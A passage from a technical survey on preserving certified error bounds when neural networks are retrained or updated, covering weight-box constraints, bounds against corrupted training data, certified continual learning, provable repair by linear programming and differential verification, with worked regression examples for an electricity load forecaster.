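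$$L = |T| + \lambda\Big(\delta-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\phi_{\mathrm{IBP}}(T,x_i,y_i)\Big).$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the penalty for breaking the limit. It rises when the box is too large and falls when there is slack, while the box's bounds follow the gradient of $L$. In the two-weight example, the centred box with the largest area would let $a$ move by 0.0375 and $b$ by 0.075, because $a$ has twice the effect on the prediction. The final box might still break the limit slightly, so a separate pass checks it. In the experiments, that pass used actual accuracy, while the search used a smooth substitute. Regression would need no substitute, because squared error is already smooth.

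The largest box is often not the best one for learning. If a neuron outputs zero on every old example, its output weight can vary without limit, so the box can grow enormously without giving useful freedom. In one digit experiment, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that the best boxes for learning the next task appeared early in the search. Later boxes were larger but left the weights that mattered most almost fixed. The method therefore saves several boxes during the search and certifies each. During the update, it clamps the weights to the nearest box or to the one that gives the lowest loss on the current batch.

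If the operator stores old examples, the weights don't have to stay inside the overlap of the old boxes, because software can search for a new box around the current weights that meets every old error limit. In the two-weight example, the model is at $a=1.05$ and $b=-0.45$, and neither weight can rise. If an update lowers $a$ to 1.03, a new box can let $b$ rise to −0.41, beyond its old upper limit, and both examples still have errors of at most 0.25. Repeating this can move a model far from its first weights while still meeting every error limit. This can require a lot of old data. The experiments stored up to 15,000 digit images, a quarter of the standard training set.

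### Leaving room for the next task

The search can also favour weights that the next task is likely to need. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested this on a pair of digit tasks by freezing some weights and searching for a box over the rest. They ranked the weights by Fisher information, the importance measure that EWC uses, and by synaptic intelligence, which estimates a weight's importance from its part in earlier training. Without freezing, accuracy on the second task was 0.20.

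| Examples used for the ranking | Share frozen | Accuracy, synaptic intelligence | Accuracy, Fisher information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next task | 50% | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Next task | 70% | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Next task | 82.5% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Next task | 90% | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Next task | 95% | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Old task | 5% | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Old task | 30% | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Old task | 50% | 0.14 | 0.14 |

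Examples from the next task make a large difference, because the search can then leave room for the weights that matter for that task. However, only a narrow range of settings works well, and even at the best one, accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.15 to 0.18. The operator also needs to know roughly what the next task will be. A utility that plans to connect a new housing estate might have data from a similar one, but it won't have examples of a change it doesn't expect.

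### Results with large networks

On five digit-classification tasks, the method was competitive with the usual defences when the model had to distinguish all ten digits. When the model only had to tell odd from even, the method preserved accuracy on the first task better than the usual defences did. Training on two of these tasks took 43 seconds, compared with 16 for plain training and 70 for InterContiNet. InterContiNet's guarantees were often close to its measured accuracy, but mainly because its boxes had collapsed. All models in a tiny box perform alike, so a tight guarantee can result from a collapsed box.

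For colour photographs, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained a larger network on the first task and then froze everything except the final classifier, so the boxes cover only that classifier. In the setting with two shared labels, accuracy was consistently higher than with the usual defences, but the guaranteed accuracy was lower than those defences achieved in practice. The team also froze language models and trained a single linear layer on their outputs to detect hate speech or classify sentiment, and obtained useful guarantees on the original task.

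Freezing most of the network gives up a lot of flexibility, but it is probably the most promising arrangement for regression. If $h_j(x)$ are the values entering a linear output layer and weight $j$ may move by $r_j$, the error on an example is at most

$$|f(x)-y| + \sum_j r_j\,|h_j(x)|.$$

This is exact for each example, since a single linear layer adds no slack. None of these papers tested it on a regression task.

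The frozen part must stay exactly the same, including its number format. In *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models*, a certified set of 50,623 possible sign changes in GPT-2's output layer remained safe when the model stored its intermediate results at one level of compression. Stronger compression changed the values entering that layer and made some of the permitted edits unsafe.

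### Which data can certify a box

A box search enlarges the box until the worst-case average on its examples just meets the limit. Those examples are no longer a fair test of the box, because the search used them to choose it. InterContiNet has a more basic problem, which is that it computes its guarantees on the training set, so they provide little assurance about new data.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues require held-out examples, but their printed algorithm uses the same dataset for training and for the box search. They also state their sampling-error correction for a single updated model, but the certificate has to cover every model in a box that the search chose using the data.

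A further set of fresh examples solves both problems. Once the box is fixed, the operator computes, for each fresh example, the largest loss that any weights in the box could cause. These worst-case losses are independent and identically distributed, so a standard correction applies to their average if the loss has a known upper limit. Suppose the average is 0.040 and the correction is 0.008. With the chosen confidence, the true mean loss is then at most 0.048 for every model in the box, because no model in the box can have a loss above the worst case on any example. The correction must be larger if the operator wants to choose between several saved boxes.

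The fresh examples can then be reused for training. For example, a grid operator could certify a box with March's data and train April's model on the same data, as long as the weights stay in the box. This reuse is valid because the guarantee covers every model in the box; a guarantee about a single model would not allow it. The operator needs new examples only to certify another box.

### Bounding the weights that training can reach

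Sosnin and colleagues start from the opposite end. They take the training procedure as given and compute a box that contains every set of weights it could produce if someone altered a limited number of examples by limited amounts. They were concerned with data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data, but a faulty electricity meter has the same effect. Their method, Abstract Gradient Training, works as follows:

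1. The box starts as a single point, the initial weights.
2. For each batch of examples, interval arithmetic finds the lowest slope $g_L$ and the highest slope $g_U$ of the loss for each weight. These cover every weight setting in the current box and every permitted change to the batch.
3. With step size $\eta$, the limits $[w_L, w_U]$ become $[w_L-\eta g_U,\ w_U-\eta g_L]$.
4. After the last batch, interval propagation bounds the error of every model in the final box.

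Suppose the one-weight network $wx$ starts at $w=1.05$ and trains on an example with input 2, whose recorded answer of 2.6 may be wrong by up to 0.1. The slope of the loss is $4(2w-y)$, which lies between −2.4 and −1.6. With a step size of 0.05, the new weight is between 1.13 and 1.17. The old bound of 0.1 on inputs from 0 to 1 requires a weight between 0.9 and 1.1, so the update would break the bound whatever the correct answer is. With a step size of 0.02, the new weight would be between 1.082 and 1.098. That range lies inside the safe one, so the operator would know before training that the update is safe without clamping.

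The reachable box becomes loose over many steps. After a second step of size 0.05, the method computes a range from 1.162 to 1.258, but training can only reach weights from 1.178 to 1.242. The computed range is too wide because the method pairs the lowest weight with a slope that belongs to the highest weight, and this error compounds. After ten steps, the computed range is about 2.8 wide, while the true range is only 0.1 wide. Sosnin and colleagues accordingly report that useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual.

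Sosnin and colleagues' experiments include regression. One model, with a single hidden layer of 50 neurons, predicted household electricity use. They trained it in one pass through about two million records, in batches of 10,000. The guaranteed limit on the test error became looser with more altered examples, larger alterations and larger networks, and tighter with larger batches. Another model predicted steering angles from camera images. They retrained only its last layers, on a video with difficult lighting and possibly incorrect labels. The error on that video fell, but the guaranteed limit became looser as the number of suspect labels grew. In both cases, the permitted number of altered examples applies to each batch, not to the whole dataset.

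These guarantees tend to be stronger for regression than for classification with many labels, because the usual classification loss has especially loose intervals. However, they cover a narrower range of updates than a safe box does, because a reachable box allows only limited departures from a dataset the operator already has, while a safe box allows any new data.

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to the addition and removal of training examples, and computes tighter boxes with mixed-integer programming, a slower but more precise kind of optimisation. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) uses reachable boxes to bound the gap between a model's loss on its training data and on new data. If swapping any one training example can never change the loss on any case by more than some amount, the expected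 gap is at most that amount. Since an operator has only one dataset, the method also bounds the effect of swapping several examples at once and uses the result to cover other datasets from the same source. The main theorem bounds the average gap over possible training sets, so the gap for the deployed model could be larger.

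## Retraining with the certificate and repairing it when it breaks

A weight box protects a bound by restricting the update before training starts, sometimes so tightly that the model learns little. An operator can instead use the old certificate to guide training, then check whether the bound still holds and repair the network if it doesn't. Pham and Sun developed a method of this kind, which they call certified continual learning.

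The method is for classifiers, and "regression" in the paper's title appears to mean behaviour that gets worse after an update, as in software engineering. Pham and Sun describe their problem as a generalisation of suppressing "regression errors" in neural networks, and they train with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. However, the method works on ranges of neuron values, so much of it could also work for a network that predicts numbers.

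### Training with reminders

Each certificate stores a lower and an upper limit for every neuron, which the verifier DeepPoly calculates. An update then has four steps:

1. Draw a few random inputs from each certified region, label them with the old network's predictions, and add them to the new data.
2. Train on this enlarged dataset, with a penalty when neuron values leave their certified limits.
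3. After each pass through the data, check every certificate layer by layer. If one has failed, run the verifier again, because the property may still hold for a different reason.
4. If the verifier can't prove the property either, adjust the network's biases, which are the constants that neurons add to their weighted sums.

Pham and Sun drew five samples per certificate for the aircraft networks and ten for the others. They kept the number small because these samples don't follow the distribution of real data, and too many could change the network's behaviour in unexpected ways.

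For a neuron with value $v$ and certified limits $l$ and $u$, the penalty is

$$\mathrm{dist}(v,[l,u])=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } l\le v\le u,\\ \big(v-\tfrac{l+u}{2}\big)^2 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The training program sums this over the layers for every training input inside a certified region. Real examples rarely fall inside one, so the penalty acts mostly on the drawn samples. Like the EWC penalty, it discourages movement but sets no limit on it, so the guarantee has to come from steps 3 and 4.

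### Resetting a bias

Suppose a neuron computes $w\cdot x+b$, and the values $x$ entering it stay within their own certified limits. The program can then calculate the lowest and highest possible values of $w\cdot x$. The neuron stays between $l$ and $u$ if its bias satisfies

$$l-\min(w\cdot x)\;\le\; b\;\le\; u-\max(w\cdot x).$$

The method sets $b$ to the midpoint of this range. If several certificates apply, $b$ has to satisfy all of them, and the algorithm drops any certificate that would leave no possible value for $b$. Pham and Sun prove that every certificate the algorithm keeps is valid, but not that it keeps all the old ones.

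A new bias shifts a neuron's range but can't make it narrower. In one of the aircraft networks, the certificate limited the third output to between 2.04 and 2.39, a width of 0.35. After retraining, the calculated range of $w\cdot x$ for that output was about 1.73 wide, so no bias could fit it within those limits. The other four outputs had the same problem.

Storing only intervals may have made this worse. In the two-neuron example network, intervals give an output range of −0.5 to 2, wider than the 0 to 1.5 that linear bounds prove. A layer-by-layer check would therefore reject a certificate for the tighter range even if the network had not changed. Running the verifier again avoids this false alarm, but the bias formula still uses the looser intervals.

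### Widening the certificate

A certificate often proves more than the property needs. The aircraft property required only that the first output never be the largest. The certificate kept the first output below 1.7532 and the third above 2.0411, so the third was always larger by at least 0.2879.

Pham and Sun look for such slack with Craig interpolation, a technique from logic. If statement $P$ implies statement $Q$, a Craig interpolant is a statement that follows from $P$, implies $Q$, and uses only variables that appear in both. They took the certificate's last constraint as $P$ and the property as $Q$. A solver returned the interpolant "the third output is at least the first plus 0.2880". This sets no upper limit on the third output and no lower limit on the first, so the certificate's limits in those two places could move.

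The method raised the third output's upper limit from 2.39 to 4.77 and lowered the first output's lower limit from −3.35 to −6.70. The third output's bias could then lie between 1.34 and 2.34, and the first output's between −3.48 and −1.14. With the new biases, the network satisfied the property again, and its accuracy fell from 86.2% to 85.2%. Some loss is unsurprising, because changing a bias shifts the output by the same amount for every input, including those far from the certified region. Accuracy fell much further when Pham and Sun widened the limits more, so they recommend widening gradually and stopping as soon as the property holds.

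### How well the certificates survived

The table compares the full method with simpler ways of retraining. Each cell gives the number of properties that still held and the network's accuracy. For digits and photographs, the first row covers five labels and the later rows cover ten.

| Training | Aircraft (42 properties) | Digits (25) | Photographs (25) | Income (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 42, 89.6% | 25, 98.8% | 25, 65.3% | 10, 84.8% |
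| New data only | 37, 89.3% | 0, 46.9% | 0, 37.0% | 10, 81.9% |
| New data and drawn samples | 41, 89.5% | 25, 75.3% | 25, 29.6% | 10, 83.5% |
| New data and a fifth of the old | 42, 90.8% | 23, 93.0% | 4, 46.8% | 10, 84.1% |
| Full method | 42, 89.4% | 25, 74.7% | 25, 33.0% | 10, 82.6% |
| Full method and a fifth of the old data | 42, 90.7% | 25, 93.2% | 25, 39.8% | 10, 84.1% |

The full method kept all 102 properties, and the drawn samples alone were enough to keep 101. Only one network, the aircraft case described above, needed new biases from the repair step. This is good evidence that the samples work, at least on these small networks, but only one success supports the repair step.

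The method also added little running time. On a six-core processor, it took 7 minutes 57 seconds for the photographs, compared with 7 minutes 26 seconds for plain retraining, and it added at most seven seconds on the other datasets. Larger networks would take more computation to verify, and Pham and Sun expect their method to scale no better than the verifiers it depends on.

They also retrained two networks four times in a row. Each network first learned two classes, received 25 certificates for images from those classes, and then learned the other eight classes two at a time. These are the results after the last stage:

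| Training | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| New data only | 0, 19.5% | 0, 17.4% |
| New data and drawn samples | 25, 33.4% | 25, 19.5% |
| New data and a fifth of the old | 25, 90.1% | 8, 45.8% |
| Full method | 25, 34.2% | 25, 18.2% |
| Full method and a fifth of the old data | 25, 89.5% | 25, 33.8% |

The photograph network kept all 25 certificates while its accuracy fell to 18.2%. This is possible because each certificate covers only one image and versions of it in which no input value differs by more than 0.001, whereas accuracy is averaged over test images from all ten classes.

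The full method ended with 64.4% accuracy on zeros and 78.1% on ones, which had certificates, and over 95% on eights and nines, which it had just learned. It classified none of the digits from 2 to 7 correctly. With a fifth of the old data, accuracy was at least 74.8% on every digit. Pham and Sun suggest adding certificates for each new batch of data, which would protect more of the classes, but they didn't test this over several stages, so storing some old data looks like the safer choice for now.

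Properties can also fail and then hold again. When the photograph network was trained with a fifth of the old data but no certificates, the number of valid properties over the five stages was 25, 18, 15, 17 and 8. An operator who checked only occasionally could miss a time when a promised property was false.

### What changes when the output is a number

For a regression network, squared error replaces cross-entropy, and the property becomes a range for the output or its error. The penalty and the bias formula stay the same. None of the experiments tested this version, but the example network shows what to expect.

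On inputs from 0 to 2, the network's error against the reference $0.75x$ ran from 0 to 0.25, and the tolerance was 0.3. The new example from the discussion of weight boxes, with input 2.5 and answer 2.1, moved the output weights to 1.08 and −0.40 when nothing restrained them. The error now reaches 0.33 at input 1, which breaks the bound. If the output also has a bias $c$, which starts at zero, the bound holds again when

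$$-0.3 \le c \le 0.3-0.33=-0.03.$$

Setting $c$ to the midpoint, −0.165, keeps the error on the old region within 0.165, which is better than before the update, but makes the network miss the new example by 0.165. Setting $c=-0.03$ would restore the bound and miss the new example by 0.03. A regression version should therefore probably use the smallest shift that restores the bound, plus a little for rounding. If the error varied by more than 0.6 across the region, no choice of $c$ would restore the bound.

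Craig interpolation also has less room to loosen a certificate for an output range. The aircraft property compared two outputs, so one limit on each could move freely. Both limits of an output range matter, so a certificate can widen only by the margin between the proven range and the range the operator promised.

The labels on the drawn samples are a bigger problem. At input 1, the old example network predicts 1, but the reference value is 0.75. Labeling a sample with the old prediction trains the updated network to repeat an error of 0.25, which leaves only 0.05 before the bound fails. A classifier has this problem only where the old label was wrong, but a regression network is slightly wrong almost everywhere. An operator who knows the reference should use it to label the samples. If the reference is unknown, fresh measurements from the old region, where available, are better labels than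 old predictions.

The digit and photograph networks also had an advantage that a regression network usually lacks. They gained new neurons and outputs for the new classes, and the new neurons did not feed into the old ones. When a demand forecaster learns about a new season, any new neurons must feed the same demand output, so they can break its old bound even if every old weight stays fixed.

### Repair as a linear program

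Resetting biases makes no use of the other weights, which could also help correct the output. Provable repair combines the whole task into one problem of finding the smallest change to the weights that makes the output meet stated limits.

This is easy for a linear output layer, because the output is linear in the output weights and bias. In the example, a repair can change both output weights and the bias. On inputs from 0 to 2, the network and the reference are straight lines except for a bend at 1, so the error stays within 0.3 over the whole range if it is within 0.3 at 0, 1 and 2. The operator can also require the correct answer on the new example. Minimising the total change under these conditions is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. The solution changes the second output weight from −0.40 to −0.38 and sets the bias to −0.03. The network then fits the new example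 exactly and keeps the old bound, which changing the bias alone could not achieve.

Earlier layers are harder. Changing a weight there alters the slope of the output and also moves the points where neurons switch on or off, so the output no longer depends linearly on the change. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, get around this by making two copies of the network. One copy decides which neurons are on, and the other calculates the output. If a repair changes one layer of the copy that calculates the output, the switching points stay where they were, and

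$$f_{\text{new}}(x)=f(x)+J(x)\,\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ lists the weight changes and $J(x)$ the slope of the output with respect to each of them. This equation is exact, so a linear program can find the smallest repair in a chosen layer or prove that the layer has none.

One of their examples requires the output to lie between −0.8 and −0.4 for inputs from 0.5 to 1.5, as a regression bound would, but the network gives −1 for every input from 1 to 1.5. The output bends only at 1, so the program needs conditions only at 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Changing one weight by −0.2 moves the outputs at those three points to −0.4, −0.8 and −0.7, which also brings the outputs for all inputs between them into range.

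Using two copies can make the repaired output jump, which matters more for regression than for classification. When Sotoudeh and Thakur repair the same network at only two points, 0.5 and 1.5, their formulas make the output jump from −1.6 to about −0.47 at input 1. The requirements hold at both points, but two nearly identical inputs can get very different predictions. A network with such a jump also has no finite Lipschitz constant, so the covering argument doesn't work for it.

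### Repairing an ordinary network

Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023), in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, keep a single ordinary network, whose output is continuous. They add constraints to the linear program to fix which neurons are on for each listed input. The program can then change the weights of one layer and the biases of that layer and all later ones.

An output that meets the limits at both ends of a region can still break them in between if it bends there. In one example, the output had to lie between 0 and 0.4 for inputs from 1.5 to 3. A repair at the two ends gave 0.35 and 0.40 at those points but about 0.53 at input 2. The method therefore moves the bend out of the region before repairing the ends. With more than one input, it makes the network linear across a box of inputs and then repairs the corners.

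The method makes the network linear across a box, which an error bound doesn't require, so it may fail even when another repair exists. A linear function also can't follow a curved reference closely over a large box, so a regression bound could need many small boxes. The number of corners in a box doubles with each extra input, from 32 with five inputs to over a million with twenty.

*Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (Tao and Thakur, 2024) presents PREPARED, a tool that avoids listing corners by building interval bound propagation into the linear program. The solver therefore chooses the weights and the neurons' limits together. PREPARED can change weights and biases in the first layer it edits, but only biases in later layers, because an unknown weight times an unknown limit would not be linear. The program requires the limits on the output to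 lie inside the promised range.

This suits regression bounds well, because an operator can give each small box of inputs its own output range. For example, suppose the reference is $0.75x$ and the tolerance is 0.3. On inputs from 1.0 to 1.2, the reference runs from 0.75 to 0.90, so keeping the output between 0.60 and 1.05 is enough to meet the tolerance. The method can fail to find a repair that exists, because its intervals may be too loose.

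Tao and Thakur tested PREPARED on problems from the 2022 verification competition in which a network violated a property. It solved all 423 problems that involved a single property, while two alternatives that combined earlier editing methods with a verifier solved 185 and 117. When a network had to satisfy all its properties at once, PREPARED solved 62 of 66 problems, and the alternatives solved 45 and 48. They also trained a network to model a geodynamics process under physical constraints, which is much closer to regression than the image and text classification in their other experiments.

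One small but direct test on regression comes from *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao and Thakur, 2025), which trains a network to compute $-x\cos x+\sin x$ for inputs from 0 to $3\pi$. The function's slope always lies between $-x$ and $x$. Ordinary training with a penalty left the network's slope outside those limits in 4.30% of cases. Editing the weights to enforce the limits reduced this to zero and also lowered the mean squared error from 0.00425 to 0.00011. But the proof covers the slope only at chosen inputs, so by itself it doesn't bound the slope over the whole range.

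*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) includes a simple method that bounds the values entering a classifier's last layer, then finds the smallest change to that layer's weights and biases that guarantees fairness. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) applies repair to networks that control physical systems.

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) studies how hard it is to decide whether changing at most $k$ weights can repair a network. The question has the form "is there a change such that, for every input, the output is acceptable?", and the paper conjectures that it is among the hardest problems of that form. Fast methods avoid this difficulty because they are allowed to miss some repairs.

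The same paper points out that repair tools search over continuous weights and then round them. Rounding can undo a repair, because the smallest repair usually lies exactly on a limit. In the example, the linear program leaves an error of exactly 0.30 at input 1, so rounding could push it over the limit. An operator should ask for a slightly tighter limit, such as 0.299, and verify the network again with its rounded weights.

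### Damage outside the repaired region

A repair guarantees only that its constraints hold, so it can make predictions worse on inputs they don't cover. Tao and colleagues compared three methods by using each to repair a network's predictions on 100 foggy images of digits. The third method, from *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021), adds a small patch network for each faulty linear piece of the original network. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each method lost on clear digits and gained on other foggy ones.

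| Method | 3 layers, 100 neurons wide | 9 layers, 100 neurons wide | 9 layers, 200 neurons wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies (Sotoudeh and Thakur) | lost 2.1, gained 23.3 | lost 9.6, gained 9.2 | lost 3.9, gained 6.6 |
| Ordinary network (Tao and colleagues) | lost 1.3, gained 31.5 | lost 2.7, gained 19.1 | lost 1.4, gained 24.7 |
| Patch networks | lost 0, gained 0 | lost 0, gained 0 | lost 0, gained 0 |

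The patches did no damage, but they fixed nothing beyond the listed images, and they take a lot of memory and compute. In another test, 500 patches increased a network from about 150,000 parameters to 318 million, and evaluating one image took a minute. Tao and colleagues also found that this method can return an incorrect network when neighbouring regions have different requirements, so its results need a separate check.

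Ordinary fine-tuning on the faulty examples usually does more harm than repair does. Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired an aircraft network on ten two-dimensional slices of its input space in 21 seconds. All 5,466 test points that had been correct stayed correct. Fine-tuning broke 650 of them and, after more than an hour, still hadn't fixed all the points it was training on.

Provable repair sometimes does more harm. Tao and colleagues repaired the same aircraft network on 24 small boxes. This also fixed all 169,625 known violations outside the boxes, but it created new ones at roughly 1.7 million (0.60%) of about 284 million points that had been safe. They then divided the whole valid input space into 27,600 pieces and repaired the network on all of them at once. This took 102 seconds and proved all five safety properties everywhere they apply. An operator should likewise include every bound still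 in force in a repair, not just the broken one.

Accuracy doesn't measure side effects in regression, so the operator has to look at how far predictions move. After a repair to the last layer, the prediction at input $x$ changes by

$$\sum_j \Delta w_j\,h_j(x)+\Delta b,$$

where $h_j(x)$ are the values entering that layer. In the example, the repair moves predictions by at most 0.03 on inputs from 0 to 2, but by 0.15 at input 10. The smallest change in the weights is therefore not always the smallest change in the predictions. Tao and colleagues minimise both, but only at the inputs under repair. An operator could add stored examples from elsewhere, with a limit on how far each prediction may move.

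### When to train again from scratch

Pham and Sun advise training a new model when accuracy has become too low or when the certificates can't be repaired. But a failed repair doesn't always mean that repair is impossible. A method that proves no repair exists proves it only for the layer it was allowed to change, and methods that use looser bounds may have missed one. It makes sense to try other layers, smaller boxes and a tighter verifier before retraining. The operator should also check whether the old bound still describes the truth.

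Starting again is the better choice when repairs keep succeeding but the error on ordinary data keeps rising, as it did over the five stages with photographs. An operator can set a limit on that error before the first update, to catch the rise even if every certificate is still valid. Starting again also makes sense if the network is too small to meet all the bounds at once, since repairing its existing weights can't add capacity.

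The obstacles to retraining are mostly practical. Sotoudeh and Thakur point out that full training can take days or weeks, that the original data may be lost or deleted for privacy reasons, and that retraining can introduce new faults. A load forecaster with a complete archive has few of these problems, and retraining the model every month may be simpler than repairing it. A company that bought its model from a supplier may only be able to repair it. Retraining from scratch also requires a new proof for every bound.

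## Checking an updated model without starting again

Strictly speaking, any change to the weights requires a new proof. But most updates are small, and much of the work behind the old proof still applies, or nearly does. An operator can reuse that work in two ways. The first is to bound how far the new outputs can be from the old ones and add that bound to the old error bound. The second is to keep the structure of the old proof and recompute only the parts the update affected.

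### Adding the difference to the old bound

For any input $x$, the triangle inequality gives

$$|f_{\text{new}}(x)-g(x)| \;\le\; |f_{\text{new}}(x)-f_{\text{old}}(x)| + |f_{\text{old}}(x)-g(x)|.$$

If the old network's error is at most $\varepsilon$ throughout a region, and the old and new networks' outputs differ by at most $d$ there, the new network's error is at most $\varepsilon+d$ there. Differential verification means proving such a bound $d$.

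The limit depends only on the two networks, so finding it doesn't require the reference $g$ or any old data. This helps when the first proof took a long time. Yang and Rinard's solver ran for 15 hours to bound their camera network's offset error by 12.66 units. If an update moved the offset estimate by at most 0.5 units for every image within the pixel limits, the new bound would be 13.16 units, and nobody would have to repeat the original calculation.

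The same step works for the mean absolute error, which can't rise by more than $d$ if every input lies in the region where $d$ holds. Adding $d$ to a guaranteed bound on the old model's mean error therefore gives a guaranteed bound for the updated model, even if the updated model was trained on the examples used to derive the original bound.

### Following both networks layer by layer

Suppose an update moves the output weights of the two-neuron example network from (1, −0.5) to (1.02, −0.52). On inputs from 0 to 2, the old output runs from 0 to 1.5 and the new one from 0 to 1.52. If we compare only these ranges, one network could output 0 while the other outputs 1.52, so the proved limit on the difference is 1.52. That limit is useless, and it would still be 1.5 if the update had changed nothing, because the comparison doesn't use the fact that both networks receive the same $x$.

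Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, avoid this by computing limits on the difference itself. Their tool goes through both networks in lock-step, one layer at a time, and bounds how far apart each pair of matching neurons can be. Let $v$ be a neuron's value in the old network and $v+\delta$ its value in the new one. If the weight on its outgoing connection changes from $w$ to $w'$, the contribution to the next layer changes by

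$$w'(v+\delta) - wv \;=\; w'\delta + (w'-w)\,v.$$

The first term is the difference carried forward from earlier layers, and the second is the effect of this layer's weight change. Adding both terms across all incoming connections, along with any change in the constant, gives the difference at the next neuron before its ReLU.

ReLU's effect on the difference depends on the states of the two neurons. If both are on throughout the region, the difference is unchanged. If both are off throughout, it becomes zero. If either neuron might switch, the difference still lies between 0 and its earlier value, because ReLU can shrink a difference but can't enlarge it or reverse its sign. Each neuron can be always on, always off or unstable, which gives nine combinations, and Paulsen and colleagues derive limits for each.

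In the example, the update left the hidden neurons alone, so $\delta=0$ for both. Their old values lie in [0, 2] and [0, 1]. The output therefore changes by

$$0.02\times[0,2] \;-\; 0.02\times[0,1] \;=\; [-0.02,\ 0.04],$$

which gives $d=0.04$. The true limit is 0.02. The output rises by $0.02x$ up to $x=1$ and by exactly 0.02 after that.

Suppose the update also moved the second neuron's constant from −1 to −0.98. The neuron's value would then rise by between 0 and 0.02. Multiplying this rise by the new output weight of −0.52 adds a term between about −0.01 and 0, so the output changes by between −0.03 and 0.04, and the limit is still 0.04.

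If the difference is too large, ReluDiff splits the input region and repeats the check on each part. To choose which input to split, it estimates which one most affects the difference between the outputs. Ordinary verifiers tend to split the input that most affects the output, which may be a different one.

The simplest test of such a tool is to compare a network with an exact copy of itself. ReluDiff proved in under a second that the outputs never differ. Paulsen and colleagues also combined the two copies into a single network that computes the difference, and ran two ordinary verifiers, ReluVal and DeepPoly, on it. ReluVal hadn't finished after several hours, and DeepPoly, which doesn't split regions, could not have proved the result however long it ran.

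ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 harder problems, while neither of the other tools proved more than 413. For one aircraft property, ReluDiff finished all 42 networks in 47 seconds, while ReluVal took over six hours and left eight undecided. ReluVal examined more than 66 million pieces of the input space, and ReluDiff examined about 66,000. ReluDiff was less effective on a digit-recognition network with four layers of 1,024 neurons, where it proved only 22 of 100 properties when every pixel could vary.

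The networks are classifiers, but each problem is to determine whether one numerical score changes by less than a tolerance, so the results apply directly to regression outputs. The kind of update is a bigger concern, because the second network in each pair was the first with its weights reduced from 32 bits to 16. This typically changes a weight by less than 0.1%, which is much less than training usually does.

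### Tighter limits on the difference

When a neuron is unstable, ReluDiff often replaces a formula with a pair of numbers, which loses the dependence on the input, as plain intervals do. *NeuroDiff* (Paulsen et al., 2020) keeps linear formulas for the difference instead. It encloses the change in a ReLU's output between two sloping planes, much as CROWN encloses a single ReLU between two lines. It also gives some hidden differences their own symbols, so if the same uncertain difference reaches the output by two routes with opposite signs, the two copies can partly cancel.

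Their example is a small network with two inputs whose weights are rounded to whole numbers. Bounding the original and rounded networks separately and then subtracting gives a range of [−21.83, 21.12] for the difference between their outputs. ReluDiff narrows this range to [−3.11, 2.56]. Using sloping planes narrows it to [−1.97, 1.42], and adding the extra symbols narrows it to [−1.65, 1.18].

The gains were largest for strict tolerances. On the aircraft networks, whose scores run from −0.5 to 0.5, a tolerance of 0.05 was fairly easy for both tools. At 0.01, NeuroDiff proved 138 properties and an improved version of ReluDiff proved 91. NeuroDiff was more than a thousand times faster on some problems. On the large digit network, with every pixel free to vary by eight grey levels, the average limit from a single pass fell from 3.80 to 1.30. The planes alone would have lowered it to 2.39 and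 the symbols alone to 3.77, so using both reduced the limit by more than the sum of their separate reductions. These tests also compared 32-bit weights with 16-bit ones.

*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to a real update. Its tool, VeryDiff, describes each neuron by a zonotope, which is a central value plus multiples of unknowns that each lie between −1 and 1. Neurons share these unknowns, so the description tracks how they depend on the same input. VeryDiff keeps one zonotope for each network and a third, called a differential zonotope, for the difference between the two networks.

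In the example, write the input as $x=1+s$, with $s$ between −1 and 1. The first neuron outputs $1+s$. The second is unstable, so the zonotope encloses its output in $0.25+0.5s+0.25t$, where $t$ is a new unknown that covers the approximation error. The difference between the networks is then

$$0.02(1+s)-0.02(0.25+0.5s+0.25t) \;=\; 0.015+0.01s-0.005t,$$

which lies between 0 and 0.03. Splitting the region at $x=1$ makes both neurons linear on each side and brings the limit down to the true 0.02.

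The old network was proved to be within 0.25 of the reference $0.75x$, and the tolerance is 0.3. The table shows each method's result for the new network, and the result if the old bound had been 0.10.

| Method | Limit on the difference | New bound, if the old one was 0.25 | New bound, if the old one was 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracting separate ranges | 1.52 | 1.77 | 1.62 |
| Lock-step intervals | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
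| Differential zonotope, no split | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Differential zonotope, split at 1 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.12 |

The bound of 0.27 happens to equal the new network's maximum error, which occurs at $x=1$. Usually the sum is larger than the true maximum, because the old error and the change in output peak at different inputs or have opposite signs.

Recording the sign of the error as well as its size can give a tighter bound after an update. Suppose a different update lowers the first output weight to 0.9 and leaves the second at −0.5. The output falls by up to 0.2, so the triangle inequality gives an error bound of 0.45, even though the largest error has fallen from 0.25 to 0.20. The old output was between 0 and 0.25 above the reference, and the new output is between 0 and 0.2 below the old one, so the new error lies between −0.2 and 0.25, well within the tolerance. Lock-step methods already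 compute both ends of the error range, so saving them takes no extra computation.

### How well this works after retraining

Teuber and colleagues removed 21% or 51% of the weights from digit networks, trained them further to recover their accuracy, and checked whether any output score could move by more than 1. VeryDiff proved that none could in 484 of 3,200 problems and found real violations in another 310. With the differential zonotope switched off, those counts fell to 106 and 154. This is good evidence that tracking the difference between the networks still helps after gradient training. But about three quarters of the problems remained undecided within the two-minute limit, so an operator can't count on an answer after a large update.

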